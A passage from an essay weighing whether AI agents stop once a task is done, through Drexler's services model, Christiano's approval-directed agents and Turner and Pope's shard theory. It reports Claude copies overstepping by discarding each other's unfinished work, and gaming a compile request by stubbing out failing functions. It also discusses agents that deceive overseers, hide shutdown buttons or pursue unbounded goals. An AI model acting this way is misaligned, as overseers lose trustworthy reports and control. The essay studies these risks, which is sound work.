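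Some training objectives reward a service for continuing. Drexler gives the example of XiaoIce, a commercial chatbot trained partly to make conversations last as long as possible, even though each one was a limited episode. Selling an AI system as a service therefore doesn't ensure that it will stop when the result is good enough, because that depends on what its developers count as good.

### Whether services can compete with general systems

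Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, doubted that services could be both safe and competitive. He argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something as good as a unified agent.

His example was the essay he was writing. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote, and he couldn't see how one service could do the understanding while another did the writing. He also expected many services to need the same mental abilities, so it would be cheaper to build them once, in a single system that learns new jobs quickly.

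Rohin Shah, in a summary also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, reached a similar conclusion from the history of deep learning. In vision and language, systems that learn a task end to end had beaten systems with a designed structure, so he expected a single general agent to outperform a collection of services at most tasks once somebody could build such an agent.

Ngo and Shah were largely right about generality. But a general system can still do bounded jobs, and Drexler's translator was already partly general, with knowledge of everything from sport to chemistry. His argument does lose an extra layer of protection. He wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, because keeping that ability would take too many resources. A large language model can translate a letter and then plan a delivery route, so if it stays within its task, that can't be because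 it is unable to do other tasks.

Shah also questioned whether freezing a system's parameters is as reassuring as Drexler thought. A frozen system can still plan while it works, and it can learn during a job if it can store notes. But Shah told the researcher Wei Dai that all the training techniques then in use produced systems that optimize over a limited period. He thought it was unclear how anyone would train a system to plan over a much longer one. Ngo expected the pressure towards longer periods to come from whatever service coordinates the others, because it would have to carry out and monitor large plans from start to finish.

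Wei Dai asked why a bounded service, told to plan a cure for cancer, couldn't return a plan that kills everyone and deceives the people who might object. The service would stop after delivering the plan, and the harm would come when the plan was carried out. Shah replied that the dangerous subgoals would then be in the plan, where people could find and fix them more easily, though he admitted he couldn't really say why this seemed easier. His reply works as long as somebody reads the plan, but Wei Dai was imagining a developer in a hurry who had removed that step.

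### Tools and agents

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* starts from the fact that this step is expensive. The essay answers a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, who distinguished tools from agents by what they do after working out which action would score best. A tool such as Google Maps displays the result, while an agent carries it out.

Branwen first argues that if a person's approval takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the pace unless the person is removed. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where a human and a computer play as a team, the human's judgement won games at first. By about 2007, Branwen writes, more and more victories came from exploiting mistakes by the opposing team's human, some as trivial as a misclick. Ngo similarly argued that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive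 who can't improve on an AI's advice, and that the system that takes over might well receive an open-ended goal like maximizing shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this was dangerous, and thought it more relevant than other threats.

The second argument is that agents think better, because a system that can choose which data to study, what to look up and how long to compute will learn more from the same resources. An agent can also behave exactly like a tool by taking no actions except to communicate, so in principle it never has to do worse than one.

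Branwen makes a strong case that customers will prefer systems that act, but a system can act without carrying on after its task is done. Someone going to the airport will prefer a self-driving car to a map, and will also expect the car to stop at the airport. Drexler's model allows such agents as long as their tasks are bounded. One of Branwen's own examples, the sequential trial, even favours stopping. Researchers look at the results as they come in, and acting on them often lets them end the study after a fraction of the usual number of subjects.

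The argument does weaken one of the safeguards Drexler relied on. A tool stops after each answer because a person has to take the next step. Without that person, the agent or the software around it has to detect when the work is finished.

### How the model looks in 2026

Drexler thinks events have supported his view. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which synthesizes two years of his essays, argues that AI is a resource that people organize into systems with many components, and that so-called agentic workflows organize work on tasks and don't pursue goals of their own. He writes that finishing an assignment on time and within budget isn't an open-ended objective, and that optimizing for it means using fewer resources. His essay *The Resource Frame* contrasts AI with animals, arguing that evolution selected only organisms that preserved themselves, while developers select whatever does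 well on the tasks they care about. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who expects AI to inherit a survival instinct, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's argument about persistence, which starts from success at tasks.

After GPT-4 appeared, Drexler conceded that he had envisioned specialized systems for specialized services, whereas large language models provide many services with one general technology. He accepted that this weakened, though not decisively, his argument that general agents would be more complicated to build, and he now thought such agents were likely to be developed. He now argues that generality makes specialization easier, because developers can fit one model to many narrow roles through further training and instructions. He noted that the same model will also play the role of an AI bent on world conquest if someone prompts it to.

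A software project from May 2026 shows how much AI systems can do in bounded roles. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using copies of Anthropic's model Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig into Rust, which rules out many memory errors. The translation covered all 535,496 lines of code and took 11 days. Sumner thought it would have taken a small team of engineers a full year.

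The organization was very close to what Drexler had proposed. About 50 workflows each ran a loop that took the next item from a list, and separate copies of Claude wrote the code, reviewed it and applied the corrections. Reviewers saw only the changes and had instructions to assume they were wrong. When the first complete translation produced about 16,000 compiler errors, 64 copies worked through them. The job also had a clear end, because Bun already had a test suite with a million assertions that didn't depend on the programming language. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23, and eventually every test passed on all six platforms.

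The project took a great deal of persistence and still came to an end, which counts against the idea that work on such a scale needs a system with a goal of its own that it never regards as complete. The project is weaker evidence about Claude's disposition, because the loops controlled when each copy stopped. Sumner also spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows and changing them when something went wrong.

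Claude overreached in one case and did too little in another. About two minutes into the main run, copies of Claude began using commands that set aside or discard unfinished changes, and so interfered with one another's work. Sumner banned the commands. Later he asked for all the code to compile, and Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders. That met the request with as little work as possible, which is what pressure to save effort should produce when the measure of success is too loose. Drexler's waste argument therefore gives developers a reason to expect more shortcuts of this kind as well as less overreach.

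The Remote Labor Index gives a broader picture of bounded work by testing AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. It counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. A freelance project has a client and something to deliver, so the rise shows that AI systems can do much more of the kind of work Drexler had in mind. But the index grades only what the agent hands in, so an agent that finished and stopped would get the same mark as one that went on to reorganize the client's files without being asked.

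Standing personal agents fit the model less well. OpenAI launched one called Dots in September 2026, and *Fortune* reported in December that subscribers paying $20 a month had gained access. A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases on its own initiative, through the accounts its user connects. Meta sells a rival called Muse, and the news channel CNA reported in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts within a month and a half.

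In an article on what he calls open agencies, Drexler illustrated a bounded task with travel planning, in which the AI makes the reservations. A personal agent can do that. But an instruction to watch for cheap flights has no end date, so it doesn't meet the requirement that a bounded task take limited time. Even if the agent's work is described as a series of small tasks, each with an end, the agent still has to decide when to begin the next one, a decision that a translation system never makes.

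### Who pays for the extra work

In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that AI companies make their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. The numbers for Muse support that claim, but they don't show that anyone wants an agent to continue after it finishes a job. People may sign up because the agent starts work without being asked, or because it saves them from booking their own flights.

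Bun shows in more detail what one customer wanted. Sumner wanted Claude to persist until the tests passed and to show very little initiative beyond that. He asked for a mechanical translation with as few changes in behaviour as possible, and put off improving the new code until after the next release. A copy of Claude that redesigned Bun along the way would have spoiled the job. The finished version went into Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in June. Willison (2026) quotes the verdict that startup was 10 per cent faster on Linux, "but otherwise, barely anyone noticed", which was the aim. Sumner works for Anthropic, so he isn't a typical customer, but his wishes seem ordinary for someone replacing the foundations of a product that others rely on.

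Whether the market rewards stopping also depends on who pays for the computing. At Anthropic's public prices it would have cost about $165,000. If the copies had kept checking for another tenth as long at the same rate, that would have added about $16,500. Under a fixed price, the supplier pays the extra and has a reason to build systems that stop. If the supplier charges for computing, the customer pays, and the supplier earns more from a system that carries on, at least until the customer objects. In both cases, the financial pressure to stop weakens as computing gets cheaper. It does little to discourage actions like saving the passwords, which already cost almost nothing.

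So commercial pressure favours persistence before a job is done and may favour stopping afterwards, but sign-ups and benchmark scores don't measure how strongly. A company that sells agents could test this by randomly giving customers one of two versions that do equally good work. One would hand in the work when the tests pass, and the other would go on to recheck it, tidy nearby files and secure access it might need later. Customers would pay for all the computing their version used, and half of each group would also see a complete record of what the agent did. Competition selects for stopping if customers renew the version that stops more often, with or without the record, and still do so when computing is much cheaper. It selects against stopping if they prefer the busier version. If only the customers who see the record prefer the version that stops, competition selects for agents that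 do extra work without customers noticing.

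## The case from approval-directed agents: Christiano

A personal agent that runs all day has to keep deciding whether there is anything left to do. Drexler's services mostly avoid that decision because a customer starts each job and the job has an end. In the 2010s the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a rule that such an agent could use. At every moment, the agent does whatever its overseer would most approve of, and sometimes that will be to do nothing.

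Christiano explains the rule in *Approval directed agents*, an essay on Arbital, with two characters. Hugh is a human overseer and Arthur is an AI system. Whenever Arthur has to act, it goes through these steps:

1. For each available action, estimate the rating Hugh would give it if he considered it at length.
2. Take the action with the highest expected rating.
3. Start again for the next action.

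Hugh rarely rates anything himself. Arthur predicts what rating Hugh would give, so Hugh can oversee many such agents.

### An overseer for the broom

Suppose Arthur has to fill the cauldron. While it is empty, Hugh would rate "fetch water" above "stop". After the first bucket, he would rate "stop" above "pour again", and he would rate "flood the workshop to be sure" very low. So Arthur stops, and nobody has had to decide how probable success must be before the job counts as done.

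Issa Rice notes in *Possibility of act-based agents*, a collection of doubts about the idea, that Arthur is still a maximizer. In *Abstract approval-direction*, also on Arbital, Christiano contrasts Arthur with an ordinary goal-directed agent, which maximizes the expected value of U, a function that scores states of the world. Arthur instead picks the action a with the highest V(a), which measures how good Hugh would think that action was, on reflection. A small chance that the cauldron isn't full always gives the goal-directed agent a reason to fetch more water, but it gives Arthur a reason only if Hugh would think it a good one.

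Christiano does want Hugh to rate an action higher if he expects it to have better consequences. If Hugh reasoned like the maximizing broom, he would always rate "pour again" above "stop", and Arthur would flood the workshop.

Arthur also can't always tell how Hugh would rate an action, and his choice then depends on how Hugh uses the scale. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it is safe. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. To prevent this, Christiano proposes that Hugh judge the action by what Arthur knew at the time and rate a disaster far below excessive caution.

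The second half of that advice gives Arthur a reason to pour again. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 0.01 chance that the cauldron isn't full, and Hugh would give these ratings:

| Action | Hugh's rating if the cauldron is full | Hugh's rating if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 0 |
| Pour again | 0.995 | 1 |

The expected rating is 0.99 for stopping and about 0.995 for pouring again, so Arthur pours. If the second bucket cuts the doubt to 0.001, the expected rating for stopping rises to 0.999 while the one for pouring stays at about 0.995, so Arthur stops. With these ratings, Arthur keeps pouring until the doubt is below about 1 in 200. If Hugh cared less about waste and rated an unneeded bucket at 0.9999, Arthur would keep pouring until the doubt was below about 1 in 10,000.

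So Arthur still faces a penalty for effort, but Hugh sets it. The penalty doesn't shrink just because Arthur gets better at fetching water, though it may if Hugh notices that fetching water now takes little effort and stops minding.

### Why Christiano expected it to work

Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so the less capable one limits how good the decision can be. In chess, Arthur would make the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win. That seems to make Arthur a poor choice for anyone who wants help with work they can't do themselves.

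Christiano answers that the imagined Hugh has advantages the real one lacks. With powerful computers and a staff of assistants, he can spend hours on a choice that Arthur makes in an instant. He can also judge much smaller steps, such as which line of play to examine next. If Arthur makes billions of small decisions a second and the imagined Hugh thinks hard about each, the whole system could be much smarter than Hugh. Arthur could then help define a better overseer for its successor.

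Hugh doesn't have to know everything, either. Suppose a diamond is in one of two boxes and Arthur must choose. To rate the choice well, Hugh only has to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond given Arthur's evidence. Similarly, if he knows what Arthur has seen, he can judge whether another bucket is worth the trouble without knowing whether the cauldron leaks. This is far easier than saying what a good future would look like.

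Christiano also expects the design to fail gracefully. If Hugh were apathetic and only glanced at each action, Arthur would "just behave lackadaisically", and people would soon notice. A system with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the mistake. This is a plausible argument about avoiding disasters, but it is less reassuring about stopping, because a careless overseer might also approve unnecessary work. If Hugh likes signs of diligence and doesn't look closely, he might keep rating "check it once more" highly. Arthur would then keep working despite having no ambition of its own, though Hugh could end this by telling it to stop.

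Shutdown is much simpler for an approval-directed agent than for the agent Soares and colleagues described in 2015, which could gain by hiding its shutdown button or provoking someone to press it. Arthur, the approval-directed agent, compares how Hugh, its overseer, would rate each available act. If Hugh has firmly told Arthur to turn off, he would rate turning off above carrying on, even where Arthur believes it could serve him better by continuing. He would also rate hiding the button badly.

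Finally, Christiano wants approval to govern Arthur's thinking as well as its outward acts. Arthur would run a calculation because Hugh would approve of running it. This has to end at some level, because predicting Hugh's opinion itself takes computation. Below that level, Arthur just follows its program or simple learned rules. Christiano gives the example of a function he wrote that chose between two methods for the next step of a calculation. He could have labelled some cases "method A" or "method B" and trained a model to predict his choice, or to ask him when it was unsure.

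If this works, it would address Yudkowsky's worry about open-ended subprocesses, such as one that improves memory use, because Hugh would presumably think ten minutes of work on memory use was enough.

### The crater of good-enough behaviour

This assumes that Arthur predicts Hugh well. Christiano replies to doubts on that point by arguing that rough predictions are enough. In a later essay on Arbital, he used the term "act-based" for approval-directed agents and two related kinds of system, those that imitate what the user would tell them to do and those that learn what the user wants done in the short term. Elsewhere on Arbital, he explained that an act-based agent treats an instruction such as "paint all the cars pink" as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. Getting the cars painted is one consideration, and large side effects are another.

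Christiano thinks an agent needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that they wouldn't approve of being killed. An agent with a somewhat wrong picture of its user will still ask what to do and avoid manipulating the answer, and the answers will improve the picture. He describes a "massive crater" of good-enough behaviours around the right one. Developers only have to build an agent that starts somewhere in the crater, because all the behaviours inside it lead to the same place.

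Christiano acknowledges that act-based agents have only as much foresight as their users, though he thinks this is partly why they are robust. The users' abilities must also be fairly close to the AI's, although a person could take days to evaluate a decision that the AI made in seconds. He meant the arrangement to last only until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable.

Christiano later called the crater a basin of attraction. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* objects that the phrase is an abstract way of describing engineers who test a design, understand what went wrong and fix it. If so, a system moves towards the right behaviour only through people who can find and understand its faults.

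Christiano's argument that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction is better evidence against catastrophe than against overwork, because killing the user is an obvious mistake and checking the cauldron again is often sensible. An agent could be well inside the basin and still do three times the work anyone wanted. Its users could correct it if they noticed the extra work and minded.

### Whether a learned Hugh would approve of the wrong things

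Yudkowsky did not accept even the claim about catastrophe. According to Christiano's account on Arbital, he objected that a system learning to predict people might learn the general rule that they approve of whatever maximizes expected utility. It would then define "utility" using learned values that differ slightly from human ones, and do something terrible because it scored well by those values.

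Christiano was "not impressed". Predicting that Hugh would approve of his own death is a mistake, and people find it comically bad. He thought the only question was whether it looks so bad merely because people are good at predicting one another. He looks right today on this narrow point, since any current chatbot can predict that its user would rather not die. Yudkowsky's objection can still hold, because a system may predict the familiar cases correctly but have learned the wrong rule for strange ones.

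The two had argued the point at length in the comments on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*. In a thought experiment, Christiano assumed that a "genie", an AI that carries out short-term orders and regularly consults a human, is safe. He compared it with a "pseudo-genie", which consults the human only occasionally and otherwise acts on a prediction of what the human would say. He claimed that if the human behaves sensibly, the pseudo-genie will fail catastrophically only where the genie would too, or where it makes a prediction that seems obviously and badly wrong. Its other mistakes would be ordinary ones that "don't look malignant".

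Yudkowsky (2015) accepted much of this but asked to whom the bad prediction would be obvious. He imagined ten barrels that a human can look into and the AI can't. The first nine hold red balls, and the human says "red" for each. The tenth holds white balls, and the AI predicts "red" again. This looks like an absurd mistake to the human, but it was the reasonable guess given the AI's evidence.

His other example is more relevant to stopping. Suppose a person would say something important in at least one of every hundred rounds of instructions. In any single round, the best guess is that they won't say it, so a system that always acts on the best guess will never take it into account. If the remark is "that's enough now", with an independent 1 per cent chance in each round, there is a 63 per cent chance that a real Hugh would say it at least once in a hundred rounds, but the predicted Hugh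 would never say it.

Yudkowsky expected Christiano to answer that a good predictor should assign the remark a high probability by the hundredth round. Yudkowsky replied that a system with partial knowledge of people might well miss this, and that there may be no final round, only a slow decline over a million rounds. Christiano had another defence. He thought one could train a classifier to pick out instructions with even a 1 per cent chance of vigorous objection. That should catch a plan to flood the workshop, but it might let through a hundred checks one at a time, because hardly anyone objects vigorously to one more check.

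Arthur can avoid this if the imagined Hugh knows how many checks Arthur has already made and considers the total. So the design needs both a good model of what Hugh likes and a record of the work so far, in a form he could judge.

Yudkowsky thought it would be easier to get a safe task done with an AI that tries to have little impact and reports the large effects it foresees. In his view, such an AI could make a burrito without predicting what people would eventually think of AIs making burritos. Christiano doubted that this was easier, because he couldn't see how a system would know what counts as harm without predicting what its user would call harm. He hoped they could at least agree that the question was empirical. Yudkowsky worried, on the page about painting cars pink, that the decisive test might come too late. Toy systems might learn the idea perfectly because their test problems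 resembled their training problems, so their success would be weak evidence about a superintelligence.

### Searching for the highest rating

Ryan Carey, commenting on Christiano's essay about act-based agents, granted that behaviour near the good-enough region may be fine if the AI draws its actions from the range of things people do. A quantilizer comes close to doing this. But Arthur searches for the action with the highest rating, and Carey expected such a search to produce the extreme solutions the design was meant to avoid.

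Suppose, for illustration, that Hugh misjudges one possible action in a million so badly that he would rate it above every honest option. If Arthur considers a thousand actions, the chance that they include such an action is about 0.1 per cent. If it considers ten million, they will probably include about ten, and Arthur will take one of them. Hugh's judgement is equally good in both cases. In the cauldron example, "stop" won because it had only a few rivals. A more capable Arthur can think of many more, and it will stop only if Hugh rates "stop" above all of them.

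Yudkowsky made nearly the same complaint in the exchange about genies. He predicted that he would point to an extreme action that the human would approve by mistake, Christiano would add some further recursion to exclude it, and they would go back and forth for a while. If Christiano ever specified every detail of a version, Yudkowsky expected to conclude that it kills its operator. He expected Christiano to disagree, for reasons that weren't purely mathematical and that Yudkowsky wouldn't find convincing.

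Christiano applies approval recursively to Arthur's internal steps. If Arthur's search is a series of acts that Hugh would approve of, Arthur won't look for mistakes in Hugh's ratings, because Hugh wouldn't approve of looking. Another reply, in Rice's collection, is that Arthur searches over single actions, so a long scheme to deceive Hugh would need his approval at every step. This is a good defence against schemes, but it doesn't prevent the hundred checks, because Hugh would approve each one.

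Christiano didn't regard the problem as solved. In *Abstract approval-direction* he concedes that if a system learns from ratings people actually give, its proposals may become so optimized that just looking at one distorts the viewer's judgement. He notes that some researchers consider this a deal-breaker. Alex Turner later made a broader argument against optimizing for evaluations.

*Concrete approval-directed agents*, also on Arbital, describes a partial remedy. A first agent proposes an action, which goes ahead 99 times in 100. In the remaining case, a second agent may propose an alternative, and a human scores both, with help from further agents if she wants it. If a broom were about to check the cauldron a tenth time, the second agent could propose stopping. This would show the human an option she might never have thought of, but she would still have to judge it well.

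Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, tries to defend the idea without relying on the training methods Christiano proposed for it, which Byrnes thinks won't work. Following the researcher Abram Demski, he emphasizes *when* Hugh judges. An AI that wants a high rating in the future can get one by brainwashing Hugh. But if Hugh evaluates the plan before the AI acts, he will give that plan a very low score, because he hasn't been brainwashed yet.

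Byrnes thinks people sometimes work this way. Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty, and Alex takes pride in being honest. A plan to trick Hugh into thinking him honest would win Hugh's praise later, but when Alex considers it, he imagines Hugh being appalled, and that counts against the plan. The same mechanism could produce restraint in an apprentice who imagines an admired master saying "leave it alone, it's finished". The analogy shows that an intelligent mind can have such a motive. But Byrnes says people also override it, and he has no plan yet for building it into an AI.

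### Goals inside the agent

In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano wrote that probably his most important concern was whether anyone can realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed parts. To predict Hugh well, Arthur may need to plan its own research, choose calculations for their expected results and model Hugh's plans. A part that does any of this could be an optimizer that always seeks more of what it optimizes for.

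Christiano offered two answers. The better one gives each internal decision its own approval score. The other lets the parts pursue only the goal of finding an action with a high V. He thought even a crude version of the second would be fairly safe, since a mistake inside Arthur would have to cause irreversible trouble while Arthur was choosing a single action. That time limit makes the inner goal look much more like a bounded task than like paperclip-making. This holds only as long as the inner parts have that goal and no other.

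Training might not produce approval-directed agents. Christiano first thought that a search which tests agents only by their behaviour, much as gradient descent does, probably couldn't produce them. The agents that scored best on reported approval in tests might care about something else, just as evolution selected people for reproduction but people don't reliably maximize it. He later came to think that such a search probably could produce approval-directed agents, but the problem he described still has to be solved.

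Customers, like training, may push developers toward goal-directed systems. Shah (2019) argues in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* that no theorem about rational choice implies that an intelligent system must have goals, though he expects economic efficiency to produce goal-directed systems by default. In the comments, Wei Dai warned that alternatives might come to approximate goal-directed agents because they have to compete with them. Shah replied that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is a poor economic choice, at least if buyers can be persuaded of the risk.

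### Where the limit comes from

Arthur's rule does not include an instruction to stop. The broom stops because Hugh, the overseer, has had enough water. Arthur's boundedness therefore depends on its overseer, and the same Arthur would behave differently with a different one.

One advantage of Christiano's agent is that it doesn't need real laziness, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt training can instil. It needs to know what people regard as finished, and more capable systems should learn this better because it is a fact about the world. Greater capability might still weaken the link between that knowledge and the system's choices. But Christiano thinks Arthur would also get its stability from Hugh, who wouldn't approve of changes that broke this link.

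The borrowed limit is weakest where Hugh can't follow the work. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that is inventing new nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", which Hugh doesn't understand. If Hugh rates everything he doesn't understand as bad, Arthur stays within bounds but can't do the job. If he gives such ideas the benefit of the doubt, his rating no longer restrains Arthur much. Some limits survive, because Hugh doesn't need to understand the chemistry to say that nobody asked Arthur to rent more computers or copy the laboratory's passwords. But he can't say whether the chemistry needs another week of checks, so he has to rely on Arthur's account of how much doubt remains.

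Hugh may also understand perfectly well and want more. If he runs a company and wants as much profit as possible, he will nearly always rate some further action above "stop", and Arthur will continue for as long as he feels that way. Arthur still differs from a machine with profit as its own goal, because most people in Hugh's position would rate fraud low, and because Arthur will turn off if Hugh sells the company and tells it to. Approval therefore leads more directly to an agent that people can interrupt than to one that finishes, since Arthur never finishes if Hugh never wants to interrupt it.

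## The case from learned, context-bound values: Turner and Pope

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope describe agents that could stop because of what they have learned to care about. Unlike Christiano's agent, which stops when its overseer wants it to, these agents would not need anyone to rate their actions. In 2022, when Turner worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, he and Pope proposed that human values are learned influences on decisions, which they call shards, and that each shard is active only in certain contexts. Turner guesses that trained AI systems will have shards too, but says researchers will need experiments to find out.

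### How reward builds a value

CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short summary of the proposal, uses the example of a friend's smile. The mechanism goes roughly like this:

1. Someone tells a joke and a friend smiles, which activates the reward centre in the joker's brain.
2. The brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to see the friend or to tell the joke.
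3. Those thoughts now come more readily in similar situations. The person has a friendship shard, which is active when the friend is nearby and favours spending time together.
4. After many thousands of rewards the person has a great many shards, and each decision results from whichever ones are active at the time.

Developers train many AI systems with rewards. When an action earns a reward, the training program adjusts the network to make the computations behind that action more influential. Turner stresses that this doesn't have to give the system a desire for reward, and that it may just end up with habits that earned reward in the past.

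In *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, Turner (2022) describes a person who values candy. One rule in his head makes him grab candy when he is looking at it. Another makes getting candy a subgoal when he is hungry, his blood sugar is low and his current plan would take him near some. A third makes him salivate when he hears the word "candy". Turner imagines a few thousand such rules. The person would still value candy if some of them were deleted or applied at a different level of hunger. None of the rules involves maximizing a quantity of candy.

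This would make stopping quite ordinary. Suppose that training has given the broom from the cauldron example three influences, and that it does whatever has the most support. The numbers are invented:

| What the broom sees | Support for fetching water | Support for checking for leaks | Support for putting the bucket away | What the broom does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An empty cauldron | 8 | 0 | 2 | Fetches water |
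| A full cauldron | 0 | 1 | 2 | Puts the bucket away |
| A full cauldron with a puddle under it | 0 | 6 | 2 | Checks for leaks |

In the second row, the broom may still believe there is a 1% chance that the cauldron isn't full. A maximizer would act on that doubt, but this broom doesn't, because none of its influences responds to a doubt that small. Making water easier to fetch wouldn't change that.

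But training could just as easily produce a broom that never finishes. If training had often rewarded a second check, the support for checking in the second row might be 3. The broom would then check, see a full cauldron and check again. Yudkowsky's argument about persistence gives a reason to expect such habits, since training on hard problems rewards systems for looking for their own errors. Under shard theory, the habit might be active only when there are signs of trouble, such as a puddle or a failed test.

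It also matters which influence takes over when the one for fetching water switches off. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner imagines an AI that is trained to make diamonds and acquires a drive for power. This drive is active in most situations because gaining power helped with so many of the AI's training tasks. An AI like that might fill the cauldron and then turn to something much worse than fetching water. In a shard agent, a drive that is active nearly everywhere could do damage similar to that of the single, unbounded drive that Yudkowsky and Soares worry about.

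### Caring about the work and caring about the grade

Turner's most disputed claim is about how values relate to planning. He imagines that a mother whose child has been misbehaving at school can choose what the child will care about. "Evaluation-child" cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work, while "value-child" cares about working hard.

Evaluation-child will work hard only if his mother's judgement holds up against every plan he can think of. If any plan would fool her into giving a higher mark than honest work deserves, he has a reason to find it. Value-child can misjudge a plan too, but he has no reason to look for plans he will misjudge. He can also protect himself from temptation. In one of Turner's stories, his friends are chatting about the video game Fortnite before school. He predicts that he will daydream about it in class, so he asks one of them about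 the maths homework and walks away.

Turner sums this up by saying that values steer the search for plans but are not its target. Anyone who picks the highest-rated of many options tends to pick one they have overrated, and more options make this worse. Turner thinks an agent that understands this will avoid searches likely to mislead it, because being misled would get it less of what it values.

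He thinks this counts against approval-directed agents, which choose the action with the highest predicted rating and so resemble evaluation-child. He expects little trouble if the agent chooses from a short list of actions, such as "fetch water" or "stop". But if an action can be three paragraphs of English, he expects a smart agent to find text that exploits the overseer's mistakes. Ryan Carey had earlier raised nearly the same objection to Christiano's design.

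Rohin Shah replied that Turner had compared a flawed grader with a correctly instilled value. He asked why training wouldn't produce "almost-value-child", who values challenges that require hard work, and so enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Turner answered that values can be imperfect and still work, as the candy example shows. Shah agreed, but thought graders needn't be perfect either.

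They also argued over a planner that Turner had sketched in code. It starts with a plan to do nothing, generates five changes, and adopts the first one that it predicts will lead to more diamonds. It repeats this until it can't find an improvement. Shah thought this looked like an ordinary optimizer raising a score. Turner answered that the planner wants diamonds, so it would reject a plan to trick its own diamond-estimating module, whereas an agent that wanted a high estimate would welcome that plan. He added that training also affects which plans come to mind, just as an animal-welfare activist and a businessman think of different things to do. Shah replied that a case for safety would then have to be about the training, which Turner's argument had mostly left out. Turner admitted that he still lacked a satisfactory definition of the kind of agent he was warning against.

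Turner's distinction helps more with deception than with stopping. A planner that cares about the probability that the cauldron is full will keep adding buckets, as the maximizing broom did, even though it cares about the cauldron itself and isn't trying to fool anyone. A planner that cares only whether the cauldron will look full will stop after one bucket if it expects that to be enough. It stops because a second bucket would add no value, and an overseer's rating can level off in the same way.

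Steven Byrnes objected that replacing a grader with a value only hides the conflict "just off-stage". If a programmer wants diamonds and the AI learns a slightly different idea of what a diamond is, a planner that searches widely may find a brilliant way to make lots of things that only the AI would call diamonds. The AI would consider this a good plan, but the programmer would see it as exploiting a loophole.

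Turner thought he and Byrnes had disagreed partly because he had written unclearly. He objects to making a high rating the agent's main goal, but not to someone thinking of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picking the one that sounds most fun. Byrnes's point about mismatched ideas still applies to what counts as finished work. If an AI has learned that a program is finished when no warnings remain anywhere, it may rewrite files that nobody mentioned because its idea of "finished" is broader than its user's.

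### Habits in an unfamiliar place

Thane Ruthenis accepted shard theory as a description of most people most of the time, but not of people at their most effective. He imagined value-child spending a pandemic on a tropical island with a grandmother who never disciplines him. His lessons are recorded videos that he can put off indefinitely, and he can swim or eat cake whenever he likes. The situations that used to trigger his good habits are gone. If he had only those habits, he would get nothing done until he slowly formed new ones.

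But he can notice that many of his habits have made him work hard, adopt "work hard" as an explicit goal, and watch for new distractions. Ruthenis expects any powerful agent to do this, because it lets the agent cope with new places immediately. He thinks the agent will eventually work out what all its shards were for, combine the results into one goal, and maximize it.

Another commenter replied that the child's shards must have led him to adopt the explicit goal, and must keep him following it. On this view, planning is a chain of ordinary thoughts, each prompted by the one before, and there is no separate planner that could take over from the shards. The commenter also doubted that many children with values like "don't kill" and "be a good friend" abandon them when they become philosophical adults. Ruthenis answered that most people don't take their philosophies very seriously, but he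 expects a superintelligence to take its philosophy seriously.

Ruthenis has the stronger argument about unfamiliar situations, since AI companies sell agents to do work that training didn't cover. But an explicit goal can still be bounded. He suggested that a planner that turns a habit into a goal might aim to get some quantity "as high as possible" or maybe "above a certain number". An agent with the second goal could stop once the quantity passed that number. Ruthenis expects agents to maximize in the end, but turning a habit into an explicit goal doesn't by itself require that.

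Turner too expects many shard agents to become expected-utility maximizers eventually, because their shards interfere with one another. His critics sometimes overlook this concession. For example, someone who loves dogs and diamonds may daydream about dogs at work and end up with less of both. In Turner's diamond story, the AI settles such conflicts through a "values handshake", which merges its shards into one stable goal. He expects the shards to reject any goal whose results would look absurd to them.

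The merger could still leave the broom unable to finish. Before it, no influence on the broom's behaviour responded to a one per cent doubt that the cauldron was full. Afterwards, the broom might maximize the probability that the cauldron is full, and so never stop fetching water. Its old shards might have blocked a goal that led to a flooded workshop, but they would have been less likely to block one that led to another check.

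### The argument over diamonds

Soares attacked Turner's diamond story in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*. As an exercise, MIRI researchers had long asked how to build an AI that definitely makes as many diamonds as possible. The exercise avoids the difficulty of defining human values and tests only whether anyone can aim an AI at a chosen target.

Turner proposed starting with a network that already has a concept of diamonds and rewarding it for approaching them. The trainers would sometimes swap in other objects and penalize the network for approaching those. They would then set harder tasks, such as chess games and real mazes, each with a diamond at the end.

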